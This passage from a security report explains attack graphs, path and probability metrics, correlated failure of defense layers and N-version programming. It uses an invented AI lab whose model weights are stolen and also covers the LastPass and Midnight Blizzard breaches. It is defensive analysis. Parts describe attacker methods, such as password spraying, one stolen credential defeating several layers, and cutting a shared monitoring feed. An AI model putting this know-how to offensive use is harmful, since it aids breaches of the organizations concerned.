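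MulVAL combines this assumption with logic programming. It expresses the network data and attack rules in Datalog, a language for drawing conclusions from facts, and records how it derived each conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen turned these records into graphs whose size is always polynomial in the network's size, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of it.

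| Approach | What a node represents | Growth with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Swiler and Phillips | A stage of an attack | Exponential |
| Sheyner and colleagues | A state of the whole network | Exponential |
| Ammann and colleagues | A single condition or action | Polynomial |
| MulVAL | A single fact or use of a rule | Polynomial; running time grows with about the square of the number of machines |

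Singhal and Ou report that NetSPA, another program, typically scales even better, in proportion to *n* log *n* for *n* machines. Programs can also save work by grouping machines that can all connect to each other. One program that did this generated graphs for tens of thousands of machines within a minute, not counting drawing time.

### Measuring distance and counting paths

The simplest use of an attack graph is to find out whether the attacker can reach the target. If so, an analyst may want to know how hard the attack would be. One common measure is the length of the shortest path, on the theory that attackers prefer the least effort. Another is the number of paths, since more paths give the attacker more opportunities.

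These measures can give different answers about which of two networks is safer. Fernhill has two paths, one of three actions and one of four. Suppose a rival company has one path of two actions. Fernhill is safer if we compare shortest paths, because its attacker needs at least three actions, but the rival is safer if we count paths.

Idika and Bhargava, in *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, explain how shortest path length and average path length can each mislead. One of their example networks has seven one-step paths. Another has only one, and its other paths are longer. The shortest path length is one in both, although the first network gives the attacker many more easy options. Closing six of the first network's seven paths would leave its average path length unchanged. Adding a long path can raise the average, making a network look safer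 when it has become less safe.

Idika and Bhargava's remedy is to use several measures together, including the average path length divided by the number of paths. Fernhill's two paths average 3.5 actions, so it would score 1.75. An extra path of eight actions would lower the score to 1.67, as it should, but an extra path of nine would raise it to 1.78. When the measures conflict, their procedure lets the analyst decide which matter most, so the result depends partly on the analyst's priorities.

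Counting actions also treats all actions as equally difficult. Analysts can instead give each action a difficulty score, but Idika and Bhargava point out that there is no sound way to derive these scores. In the Siemens study, estimates based on how often attackers exploit each flaw put the chance of compromise at 99 percent for a device with 13 paths and 28 percent for another with 15. The paths to the first device were generally shorter, and its own flaw was more likely to be exploited.

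If the costs are known and each action has a single precondition, Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, quickly finds the path with the lowest total cost. *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation* (Khubiev, Kholodov and Petrenko, 2026) uses it as its exact reference but leaves AND and OR requirements out of its model. AND nodes complicate the calculation because several preconditions may depend on the same earlier step. At Fernhill, the attacker needs the researcher's session both to open weight storage and to get the credential. Adding up the cost of each precondition separately would count the phishing twice and give the path five actions instead of four.

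### The smallest set of fixes

A defender usually wants to know which fixes would block every path. Each path is a set of actions, and each possible fix prevents some of them. The problem is to find the smallest set of fixes that prevents at least one action on every path. At Fernhill, one fix is enough, because both paths would be blocked if the firewall allowed uploads only to the company's own account with the cloud provider.

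Finding the smallest set of fixes is hard in general. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* shows that the problem is equivalent to minimum hitting set, which is the problem of choosing the fewest items such that every set in a collection contains at least one of them. Sheyner and Wing, in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, describe the problem as NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Even 40 possible fixes have about a trillion combinations.

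Fast methods for choosing fixes exist when each fix removes only one arrow from a graph without AND nodes. But a single software update may block actions on hundreds of machines, and another fix may already have made some of those actions harmless. The value of a fix therefore depends on which others the defender chooses.

Jha and colleagues use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the best remaining option, and prove a limit on how far its result can be from the best one. Suppose there are six paths. Fix A blocks paths 1 to 3, fix B blocks paths 4 to 6, and fix C blocks paths 2 to 5. A greedy program that always chooses the fix blocking the most remaining paths starts with C, then needs both A and B to block paths 1 and 6. It selects all three fixes, although A and B alone would block every path.

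Khubiev and colleagues study a more realistic version, in which a defender with a limited budget tries either to cut off the target or to raise the cost of every path above a chosen threshold. They tested approximate methods in eight scenarios on one small network. Comparison with exact methods showed that the approximate ones found a best set of patches in 12 of 16 attempts. Exact methods are feasible at that size, so the test gives little evidence of how well the approximate methods would work on large companies' networks.

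All of these fixes address weaknesses the defender knows about. Another measure, k-zero-day safety, concerns flaws that nobody has reported yet, known as zero-days. The analyst adds an imaginary flaw to every service in the graph and calculates *k*, the smallest number of distinct imaginary flaws an attacker would need to reach the target. Fernhill has *k* = 0 because both attack paths work without imaginary flaws. If Fernhill restricted uploads and the attacker then needed an unknown flaw in the firewall, *k* would be 1.

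Adding a second firewall with the same software would leave *k* at 1, because one flaw would open both. A firewall with unrelated software could raise it to 2. But *k* counts flaws without measuring how hard they are to find, so a network that depends on one thoroughly tested program may be safer than a network that depends on two poorly written ones.

### Graphs of identities and permissions

Neither of Fernhill's paths exploits a software flaw, so a graph built only from a vulnerability scan would contain no path to the weights. To find these paths, a program needs data on who belongs to which group, what each group can read, and which credentials open which systems.

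BloodHound builds attack graphs for Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions within an organization. Its collectors gather group memberships, permissions and login sessions from the directory and the machines that belong to it. As dos Santos explains in *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), BloodHound stores identities, machines and access rights in Neo4j, a graph database. A defender can then search for a route from an ordinary employee's account to an administrator's.

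Cloud security tools build similar graphs. According to *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management* (Pathak, 2026), the nodes include running programs, identities, storage, network components and installed software. The arrows represent relations such as one identity assuming another's role, or a machine running a program. The tools request this information through the cloud provider's programming interfaces, and some also receive notices of changes as they happen.

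At Fernhill, such a tool could record that the researcher can read the group's files and that the service credential opens weight storage. It would still miss the phishing path unless it also recorded that one of the files contains the credential. Permission records don't describe what files contain, so something has to search the files themselves.

Researchers have also begun to give attack graphs to language-model agents. An agent that tests a network normally keeps its findings in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. In Dos Santos's design, a coding agent such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex instead writes each finding into a Neo4j graph and searches the graph before choosing its next step. The design also stores each tool's original output so that a person can check the evidence behind a finding.

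Dos Santos tried the database on an invented company network with 48 nodes and 50 arrows. The search found a seven-step path from a weakness rated medium to full control of the company's directory. Three weaknesses rated medium on their own became critical when rated by where they led as well. The path took about 54 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the full set of records.

The trial is limited evidence that agents can build good attack graphs. Dos Santos wrote the graph himself, so the trial did not test whether a model can construct one from the output of real tools. He also chose the weights in the severity formula. The heaviest is on whether a weakness leads to the target, which largely explains the higher ratings.

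The design also ranks nodes by betweenness, which is based on how many shortest paths pass through a node. A certificate login and a step that copies password data from the directory ranked highest. The ranking is a quick way to find places worth defending, but it doesn't identify the smallest set of fixes that would stop an attacker, who may be able to go around even the highest-ranked node.

### A test against real attackers

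In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with what human attackers achieved. They knew of no earlier test of this kind. The test took place in November 2012 on a simulated internet of more than a thousand virtual machines. The targets were 199 of these machines, which belonged to eight fictional organizations. Scripts based on the records of real office workers sent emails, browsed websites and opened files, and also clicked every link and opened every attachment they received.

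Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish Armed Forces, attacked the networks for 48 hours using only publicly available tools. They logged 134 break-in attempts and gained full control of 40 machines. Meanwhile, the researchers scanned the machines with Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner, and gave the results and the network settings to MulVAL, which found 495,360 paths.

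| MulVAL's prediction for full control | Attackers succeeded | Attackers did not succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers took over machines that MulVAL had classified as safe at more than three times the rate of those it had classified as vulnerable. MulVAL's predictions were correct for 91 of the 199 machines. Predicting that no machine would be taken over would have been correct for about 159.

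Part of this was due to the scanner, Nexpose, which had not reported the flaws attackers used on the 34 machines that MulVAL wrongly classified as safe. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still correctly predicted only 7 of the 34, because it modeled a remote attack as giving only an ordinary user's privileges, whereas these flaws gave full control. With both problems corrected, it predicted all 40 successful attacks. It also predicted all 40 if any level of access counted as a compromise, but then it classified most of the other machines as vulnerable too.

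The 34 successful attacks on supposedly safe machines are much stronger evidence against the predictions than the 74 apparent false alarms. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because a machine that the attackers failed to take over in two days may still be vulnerable. Sommestad and Sandström consider the objection that they tested the scanner rather than the attack graphs. They reply that researchers had promoted attack graphs as practical precisely because scanners could supply the data.

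The errors were not independent, though. The attackers took over 24 machines through a single flaw that Nexpose had missed, so a better scan for that flaw might have changed the results considerably. The networks also ran unusually old software, and some machines had not been updated in a decade. The test is good evidence that automatically generated graphs can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show how wrong current programs are on current networks.

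### What attack graphs leave out

Even with accurate rules, a program can't include a flaw in the graph if nobody has recorded it. Sommestad and Sandström cite an earlier study in which scanners detected only about half of the flaws in a network. Analysts can partly compensate by adding imaginary flaws, as in k-zero-day safety. Miranda and colleagues did this for the firewall mistake in their example.

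People's behavior is harder to represent. In MulVAL, an analyst can label a user as susceptible to deception. That suited the scripts that opened every attachment, but real employees are less predictable. Labeling all of Fernhill's researchers as susceptible leaves the phishing path always open, and labeling none of them removes it. Neither graph reflects that 3 percent of staff fell for the last test message.

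The data also go out of date. Pathak writes that vendors of cloud security tools may take hours or days to send customers a way to detect a newly published flaw, or several working days if a person has to write a rule about the settings under which the flaw matters. Pathak proposes generating these rules automatically within each customer's system, which would remove the wait for the vendor. The system would still have to wait for the public catalogs and would miss anything they don't contain.

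Finally, the rules may not cover what an attacker can do with a flaw. In the Siemens study, the program could not match 2,726 of 3,558 flaws, or 77 percent, to any rule about their consequences. It treated these flaws as useless to an attacker, which in effect removed them from the graph. The researchers chose this to avoid reporting false paths, but it also means real paths may be missing. The program also did not account for which updates a plant had installed, so some paths it reported may already have been closed.

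## Why layers of defense fail together

An attack graph can show that a path to a target exists, but not how likely an attacker is to complete it, which depends on the layers along the path. Most organizations use several layers of controls, a practice called defense in depth, so that one failure doesn't give an attacker everything. Here a layer fails when it doesn't stop an attack, even if its controls meet their written requirements. Fernhill's firewall failed in this sense when the weights left through an approved service.

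### The independence assumption

Suppose three layers protect a target, and each fails to stop 10 percent of attacks. People often estimate the chance that all three fail by multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, which gives 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 attacks. By the same method, a fourth such layer would reduce this to 1 in 10,000.

The multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one layer makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. The formula that always holds is

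P(all fail) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

where A, B and C are the failures of the three layers. Suppose layer B fails in half of the attacks that get past A, and C fails in half of the attacks that get past both. All three then fail in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent of attacks. This is 25 times the estimate, although each layer by itself still fails only 10 percent of the time.

A company that tests each of the three layers separately learns only how often each one fails. The share of attacks that beat all three could be anywhere from zero to 10 percent, reaching 10 percent if the same attacks beat every layer. To narrow that range, the company has to find out how the failures are related.

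### Probabilities on attack graphs

Attack graphs allow this calculation for a whole network. Wang, Islam and colleagues, in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (2008), give each action a probability that an attacker can and will take it once its preconditions hold. They work through the graph from the start. At an AND node, they multiply the action's own probability by the probabilities of all its preconditions. At an OR node with two incoming actions, they calculate P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂, the chance that at least one succeeds.

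Wang and colleagues use the small network described earlier, with a workstation, a file server and a database server. An attacker can make the file server trust the workstation (probability 0.8) and then log in remotely without a password (0.9), so this route succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The attacker can also exploit a flaw in the server's secure login program (0.1). The chance of getting in by at least one of these routes is 0.72 + 0.1 − 0.072 = 0.748. The same method gives an 87 percent chance of ordinary access to the database server. The last step, from ordinary access to full control, succeeds a tenth of the time, so the chance of full control is 8.7 percent. They interpret such figures as the fraction of attackers who would get that far.

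They assume that actions succeed independently, and they leave removing this assumption to future work. The assumption affects the result even in their example, because every route to the database server uses the same two weaknesses, the misplaced trust and the remote login. If an attacker can exploit a given weakness either on every machine or on none, then an attacker who can't exploit one of the two has no route, and the chance of ordinary access is 72 percent instead of 87.

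In that case, assuming independence makes the network look less safe than it is, because the attacker has fewer independent routes than appear in the graph. When the attacker has to get past several layers in a row, the same assumption makes the network look safer than it is. Suppose Fernhill encrypts its stored weights. An attacker now has to open the storage system, get the decryption key from a separate key server, and send the file past the firewall. Fernhill estimates that each layer fails 10 percent of the time, and multiplies to get a 0.1 percent chance that all three fail.

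However, the nightly test program needs both the file and the key, so its credential opens both the storage system and the key server. Stealing that credential defeats both layers. If the 10 percent for each of them is really the chance of that theft, an attacker gets past all three layers with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. This is ten times Fernhill's estimate, and no better than the protection two layers would give.

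The AND rule also counts the phishing twice in Fernhill's original graph, as adding up costs did, because the attacker gets the credential through the researcher's session. If phishing produces a session 78 percent of the time and the remaining steps always work, the attacker opens the storage 78 percent of the time. Multiplying the probabilities of the two preconditions gives 61 percent instead.

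### Shared steps, cycles and hidden connections

Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, correct this error by finding the conditions on which several branches of the graph depend. They calculate the rest of the graph twice, once assuming that such a condition is true and once assuming that it is false. Once the shared condition is fixed, the branches are independent and multiplying is valid. They then average the two results, weighted by how likely each case is. For Fernhill's credential, both layers fail if someone has stolen it and neither fails otherwise, so the average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 percent.

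Homer and colleagues give the example of an attacker who must complete one step and then any one of five others, each with a 50 percent chance of success. The attacker has a 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48 probability of reaching the target. Incorrectly treating the steps as five independent two-step routes gives 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76.

Cycles cause another kind of double counting. An attacker who controls one server may be able to attack another, and from there attack the first again. Returning to a server the attacker already controls shouldn't raise the chance of controlling it. Wang and colleagues therefore count only the attacker's first arrival at a condition, by removing every arrow leading out of it before calculating its probability. Homer and colleagues trace every route through a cycle without visiting the same point twice, then combine the routes while allowing for the steps they share.

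With these corrections, the probabilities can help a defender choose between fixes. In one of Homer and colleagues' example networks, an attacker has a 47 percent chance of taking over a database server. Patching the web server in front of it reduces this only to 43 percent, but patching the employees' workstations reduces it to 12 percent. The exact figures depend on rough inputs, because the researchers gave each flaw a success probability of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2 based on the exploit complexity listed in its public severity rating.

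They also tried the method on a university department's computers and found that some connections don't appear in the graph. One server had 67 known flaws and a 99 percent calculated chance of compromise, but another with only four flaws still had an 89 percent chance. The system administrator pointed out that ten flaws in one program are less dangerous than ten flaws in ten programs, because an attacker who doesn't know how to attack that program gains little from the extra flaws. On the server with 67 flaws, 62 were in Firefox. The researchers added a node to the graph for each vulnerable program, representing the attacker's ability to exploit it, and the calculated chances fell to 98 and 73 percent.

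The added node also corrects the opposite error, underestimating the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has to exploit the same flaw on two machines in a row and has a 60 percent chance of succeeding on the first. Multiplying 60 percent by itself gives a 36 percent chance of succeeding on both. But an attacker who has just exploited the flaw will almost certainly succeed again, so the true chance is close to 60 percent.

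The administrator still did not treat the two servers as urgent, because most of the flaws were in programs that people rarely opened on a server. The researchers had assumed an 80 percent chance that someone would open them. Handling shared causes correctly doesn't help much if the starting probabilities are wrong.

### The beta-factor model

These methods require the analyst to know what the layers share. Reliability engineers often don't know this in advance, so they estimate from past equipment failures how often a shared cause was responsible. They call it a common-cause failure when several layers fail through one shared weakness or event.

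The simplest way to include such failures in a calculation is the beta-factor model. Let *q* be the probability that any one layer fails, and let β be the fraction of its failures that come from a cause that defeats all the layers at once. The other failures are independent. The probability that all *n* layers fail is then approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

In the three-layer example, *q* is 0.1. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, β is also 0.1, and the formula gives 0.01 + 0.09³ = 0.0107. The joint failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent, nearly all of it from the shared cause.

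| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | Failures with a shared cause | All layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 0.10% |
| 3 | 10% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 10% | 1.01% |
| 8 | 10% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.59% |

Adding layers can't lower the joint rate below βq, which is 1 percent here. Halving the shared fraction lowers it far more than adding five layers does. The word "independent" therefore deserves close attention in RAND's benchmarks, which specify two, then four, then eight independent layers as the security level rises.

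The 10 percent is only an illustration. Nuclear regulators in the United States have collected data on common-cause failures for decades. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses failures from 2006 to 2020 and a more detailed model that separately estimates how often exactly two, three or more components fail together. For pairs of motor-driven pumps that fail to start, it estimates that about 1.1 percent of failure events disable both pumps. The share is about 3.5 percent for failures with environmental causes, such as heat or vibration.

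The number of common-cause events in the nuclear data also fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. So shared causes needn't be as common as one in ten, at least for machinery that engineers inspect closely. But a cause that disables both pumps is rare because it arises by accident, whereas an attacker searches for such a cause.

### What security layers share

Companies often buy and manage their layers separately but run them on the same few services. The table gives common examples.

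| Shared element | Layers that may depend on it | How one event can defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, the service that confirms who is logging in | Email, weight storage, key server | An attacker who can approve false logins can enter all of them |
| Administrator group | Firewall, file permissions, activity logs | One stolen account can open the route, grant the access and delete the record |
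| Vendor | Firewall, remote access, malware detection | An attacker who tampers with the vendor's updates can weaken every product |
| Operating system | Laptops, servers, machines that run the security tools | One unpatched flaw can give control of each machine in turn |
| Monitoring feed | Alerts for theft, malware and unusual logins | An attacker who interrupts the feed silences all the alerts |

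In the Swedish test of attack graphs, a single shared flaw accounted for 24 of the 40 machines the attackers took over.

Sharing services between layers also has advantages. With a single identity provider, a company can revoke a departing employee's access everywhere at once, and one small administrator group is easier to supervise than six. Splitting up every shared service would give the company more software to patch and more settings to get wrong. It may be better to identify the few layers that protect the most valuable data and make sure they don't all depend on the same service.

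### Why separate designs fail on the same cases

Layers can fail together even if they share no components. The clearest research on this concerns N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification. A computer runs all the programs on the same input and uses the majority answer. The method protects against programming mistakes only to the extent that the teams make different ones.

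Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why this is less effective than multiplication suggests. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the fraction of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on *x*. This measures how difficult the input is. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on *x* is θ(x)². But the inputs vary, and averaging over them gives

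P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ).

The squared average is the estimate you get by assuming independence. The variance, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, can't be negative. Programs written by independent teams therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another, 60 percent. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails in (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 26 percent of tosses, not 25, although neither coin affects the other.

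The gap can be much larger. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a chance of about 0.0034 percent that two programs both fail on the same input. The correct figure is 0.37 percent, or 110 times as much, because the programs all handle the most common input correctly and tend to fail on the same rare ones.

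The same arithmetic applies to security layers if some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose 90 percent of attacks are routine and get past each of three layers 5 percent of the time. The other 10 percent are skilled and get past each layer 55 percent of the time. Within each kind of attack, the layers fail independently. Each layer still fails in 10 percent of attacks overall, but all three fail in 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ = 1.7 percent of attacks, 17 times the 0.1 percent found by multiplying the three overall failure rates. A company would have this problem even if its layers shared no logins, vendors or other components.

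### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs to the same specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted a program only after it passed 200 random test cases, and they used a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them.

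They then ran every program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 such cases. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so it is practically impossible that it arose by chance. In two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

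About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Several students had misunderstood the same geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Programs from the two universities also failed together, so shared teachers can't be the whole explanation.

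The experiment covered a single problem, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, but the one with the most experience in real-time systems also made mistakes that others had made. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, and explicitly did not conclude that it doesn't work.

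Knight and Leveson's data show a considerable benefit from combining programs. Littlewood and colleagues report that Knight and Leveson examined every possible group of three programs that decides by majority vote. On average, these groups were about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were considerably less reliable than the best single programs. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment in which professional programmers built a system with a backup version, which prevented about 70 percent of the failures that the main version would have had alone.

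The question has become practical again because language models have made programs easy to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. Versions from the same model may well share mistakes, for the same reason the students' programs did.

### Deliberately different designs

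If separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, one remedy is to make them work in ways different enough to change which inputs are difficult. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would probably not reduce joint failures much.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and the formula becomes

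P(both fail) = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + (covariance of θ₁ and θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, if the inputs that are difficult for one method are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller thus showed that, in theory, deliberately different versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

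Suppose half of the attacks on a company use stolen passwords and half use malware. One layer fails against 15 percent of the password attacks and 5 percent of the malware attacks, and another layer has the opposite rates. Each layer fails against 10 percent of attacks overall, so multiplying the overall rates would give a joint failure rate of 1 percent. But if the layers fail independently within each kind of attack, both fail in 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.75 percent of attacks. Two layers that were both weak against the same kind of attack would fail together more often, in (0.15² + 0.05²)/2 = 1.25 percent of attacks.

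A defender who wants this benefit has to know each layer's weaknesses. Buying from two vendors doesn't guarantee the benefit, since both products may have trouble with the same attacks. Deliberate differences also have drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used different software versions in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against this for its 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important protection against mistakes in the requirements.

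### How attackers differ from random failures

The average failure rate over all cases is the right measure when cases arise by chance, as with Knight and Leveson's randomly chosen test cases or a pump breaking down. It is not the right measure for attacks, because an attacker can choose the worst case and use it every time.

In Littlewood and colleagues' invented example, the most difficult input occurs only 0.45 percent of the time, but 70 percent of the programs fail on it, so two programs both fail on it 49 percent of the time (0.7²). An attacker who knew about this input could send only that input, raising the joint failure rate from 0.37 percent to 49 percent. Similarly, an attacker capable of the skilled attacks in the earlier example would beat all three layers about 17 percent of the time, ten times the average over all attacks.

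Attackers can also choose their route. Suppose there are 200 routes to a company's model weights, of which 199 have a 0.01 percent chance of success and one has a 5 percent chance. An attacker who finds the weakest route has a 5 percent chance of success, while one who picks a route at random has the average chance, about 0.035 percent.

Many strong routes can also add up to a substantial risk. If each of 200 routes has three fully independent layers and so a 0.1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries them all succeeds at least once with probability

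1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

This assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently, that the attacker can find and try all of them, and that no failed attempt alerts the defenders. If all the routes pass through the same firewall, they are not independent and the chance is lower. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is still 0.1 percent. Shared causes therefore help the attacker when they connect the layers on one route, but leave the attacker fewer independent chances when they connect different routes. An analyst needs to account for both effects, as Homer and colleagues do when they calculate the chance that a dedicated attacker who tries every path succeeds on at least one.

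Retrying weakens the original one-in-1,000 estimate even if the layers are independent. Suppose each attempt on a layer has a 10 percent chance of success. An attacker who had to start again from outside after every failure would need an average of 1,000 starts to get past three layers. About 100 of these would reach the second layer and 10 the third, which makes 1,110 attempts in total. But an attacker who has passed one layer can often stay there while working on the next. That attacker needs an average of ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total.

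This assumes that each attempt is a new chance, which is reasonable for phishing, where another employee may be less careful. It isn't reasonable if the 10 percent means that the defender is 90 percent sure a firewall has no usable flaw. Repeating an attack won't help if the flaw doesn't exist, but an attacker who finds one can use it again and again, with a success rate close to 100 percent. Littlewood and colleagues explain that a program that fails on an input will always fail on that input until someone repairs the fault, although the exact conditions can be hard to reproduce.

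Attackers also learn from what they find inside. At Fernhill, nobody outside the company could know that a settings file contained the credential. The researcher's session gave the attacker access to the file and the information needed to plan the next step.

### What imperfect layers still achieve

Extra layers still help when their failures are correlated. In the beta-factor example, three layers with a shared cause of failure fail together about 1.1 percent of the time, which is 11 times as often as if they were independent, but only about a ninth as often as one layer alone. Eckhardt and Lee's result leads to a similar conclusion. The two programs in Littlewood and colleagues' example fail together 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, but about a third less often than a single program fails.

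Layers also make an attack slower and more expensive, especially if each one takes different skills to break. In Homer and colleagues' example, an attacker who can use one flaw on two machines in a row has nearly a 60 percent chance of getting past both. If the machines have unrelated flaws that are equally hard to exploit, the chance is 36 percent. The attacker also has to spend time on both flaws or hire people who know how to exploit each one. This may stop a criminal group with a limited budget, even if it only delays an intelligence agency.

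Each additional layer also gives defenders more opportunities to notice the attack. Suppose again that each attempt on a layer succeeds 10 percent of the time, and that each attempt, successful or not, has a 2 percent chance of alerting defenders, who then remove the attacker for good. The defenders catch the attacker about 17 percent of the time with one layer and about 43 percent of the time with three, because getting through three layers takes more attempts.

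This benefit depends on monitoring that keeps working after a layer fails. If the alerts for all three layers go through a single feed and the attacker can switch it off after getting past the outermost layer, the defenders' chance falls back to about 17 percent. A company can reduce this risk by sending copies of its logs to a separate system that its ordinary administrators can't change, and by treating an interruption in the feed as an alert.

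## Breaches assembled from ordinary weaknesses

Fernhill is an invented company, so all its controls could be assumed sound. Checking whether real breaches work the same way requires knowing what the attacker gained at each link in the chain, which control applied there, and whether it worked as specified, failed or was missing. Few victims publish these details. Four recent cases have enough detail to attempt the check, although two of the accounts have large gaps.

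### LastPass, 2022

The password manager LastPass keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted file called a vault. In August and September 2022, an attacker copied a backup of LastPass's customer database, including the vaults. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, later fined the company £1.2 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) is the most detailed official account of the breach.

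LastPass kept the backups in Amazon's cloud storage. To read them, a thief needed an access key for the storage and the encryption key for the backups. LastPass stored the encryption key with its source code, but only in encrypted form, so the thief also needed a third key to decrypt it. That third key was in the work vaults of four senior employees, because LastPass staff used the company's own product.

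The attacker first compromised a software developer's company laptop. Investigators never found out how, partly because the attacker had covered their tracks and partly because a scheduled operating system upgrade coincided with the attack. The developer had logged in with multifactor authentication (MFA), and the attacker used that login to enter the development environment. There they copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which contained the encrypted backup key. On August 11, Amazon's monitoring raised an alert about attempts to run commands from the developer's account without permission. LastPass opened a formal investigation the next day.

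LastPass then replaced the unencrypted credentials in the stolen code. Between August 16 and 18, it also replaced the access keys for the storage. It believed the backup key was still safe because the key needed to decrypt it was stored elsewhere.

On August 12, the day the investigation opened, an attacker broke into the home computer of an engineer, one of the four employees who had that key. The ICO has no proof that the same people were behind both intrusions. The attacker got in through the unpatched media software mentioned earlier, a program called Plex that the engineer used privately, then installed a keylogger, which records what someone types, and captured the master password to the engineer's LastPass account. The engineer had linked a personal account to the work account, as was common at the company, so one password opened both.

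The work account also required MFA. According to the ICO, the attacker got past it with a stolen trusted-device cookie, a small file that marks a device as having already passed the check. LastPass said in a statement, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the attacker captured the password "after the employee authenticated with MFA", which doesn't explain how the attacker later logged in from elsewhere. LastPass had not answered questions about its MFA when TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineers home computer* was published.

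LastPass had separated its three secrets with some care, but two of them, the key to decrypt the backup key and the access key for the storage, were in the same work vault, so one theft gave the attacker both. Fernhill's shared credential produced the same kind of common-cause failure. Replacing the access keys didn't help, because the attacker exported the vault on August 20, two days after LastPass had finished replacing them.

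The copying went on until September 22. Amazon's monitoring raised another alert on October 15, when the attacker tried something outside the account's normal activity. LastPass's security staff couldn't tell whether the activity was legitimate, so they followed their standard procedure and emailed a distribution list. LastPass was separating from its sister business GoTo at the time, and all but one of the people on the list worked for GoTo. Nobody was sure who should investigate, and 18 days passed before LastPass's security team learned of the alert. The delay did not cause the theft, which had ended three weeks before the alert.

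One layer, vault encryption, did limit the damage. LastPass encrypts the passwords in each vault with a key derived from the customer's master password, which the company never receives, so none of the secrets in the engineer's vault could decrypt them. The attacker got the email addresses of 1.6 million UK customers in readable form, but got the passwords and notes in about 1.2 million UK vaults only in encrypted form. The ICO saw no evidence that the attacker had decrypted any, though LastPass warned that customers with weak master passwords were at risk.

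The ICO faulted LastPass for letting senior employees open their work vaults from personal devices and link those vaults to their personal accounts. Staff needed a company laptop, a VPN (an encrypted connection into the network) and MFA to reach the internal network from outside. But senior employees could use a browser at home to open a vault containing the keys to the backups.

### Microsoft, 2023–2024

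Microsoft disclosed on January 19, 2024 that a group it calls Midnight Blizzard had been reading the email of some of its senior leaders and its cybersecurity and legal staff. The US and British governments attribute the group to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft published a technical account on January 25.

The intrusion began in late November 2023 with a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Login systems usually lock an account after repeated failures, so the group chose a small number of accounts and made few attempts on each. It also sent the attempts through home internet connections to make them look ordinary. One guess opened an account without MFA in an old test environment.

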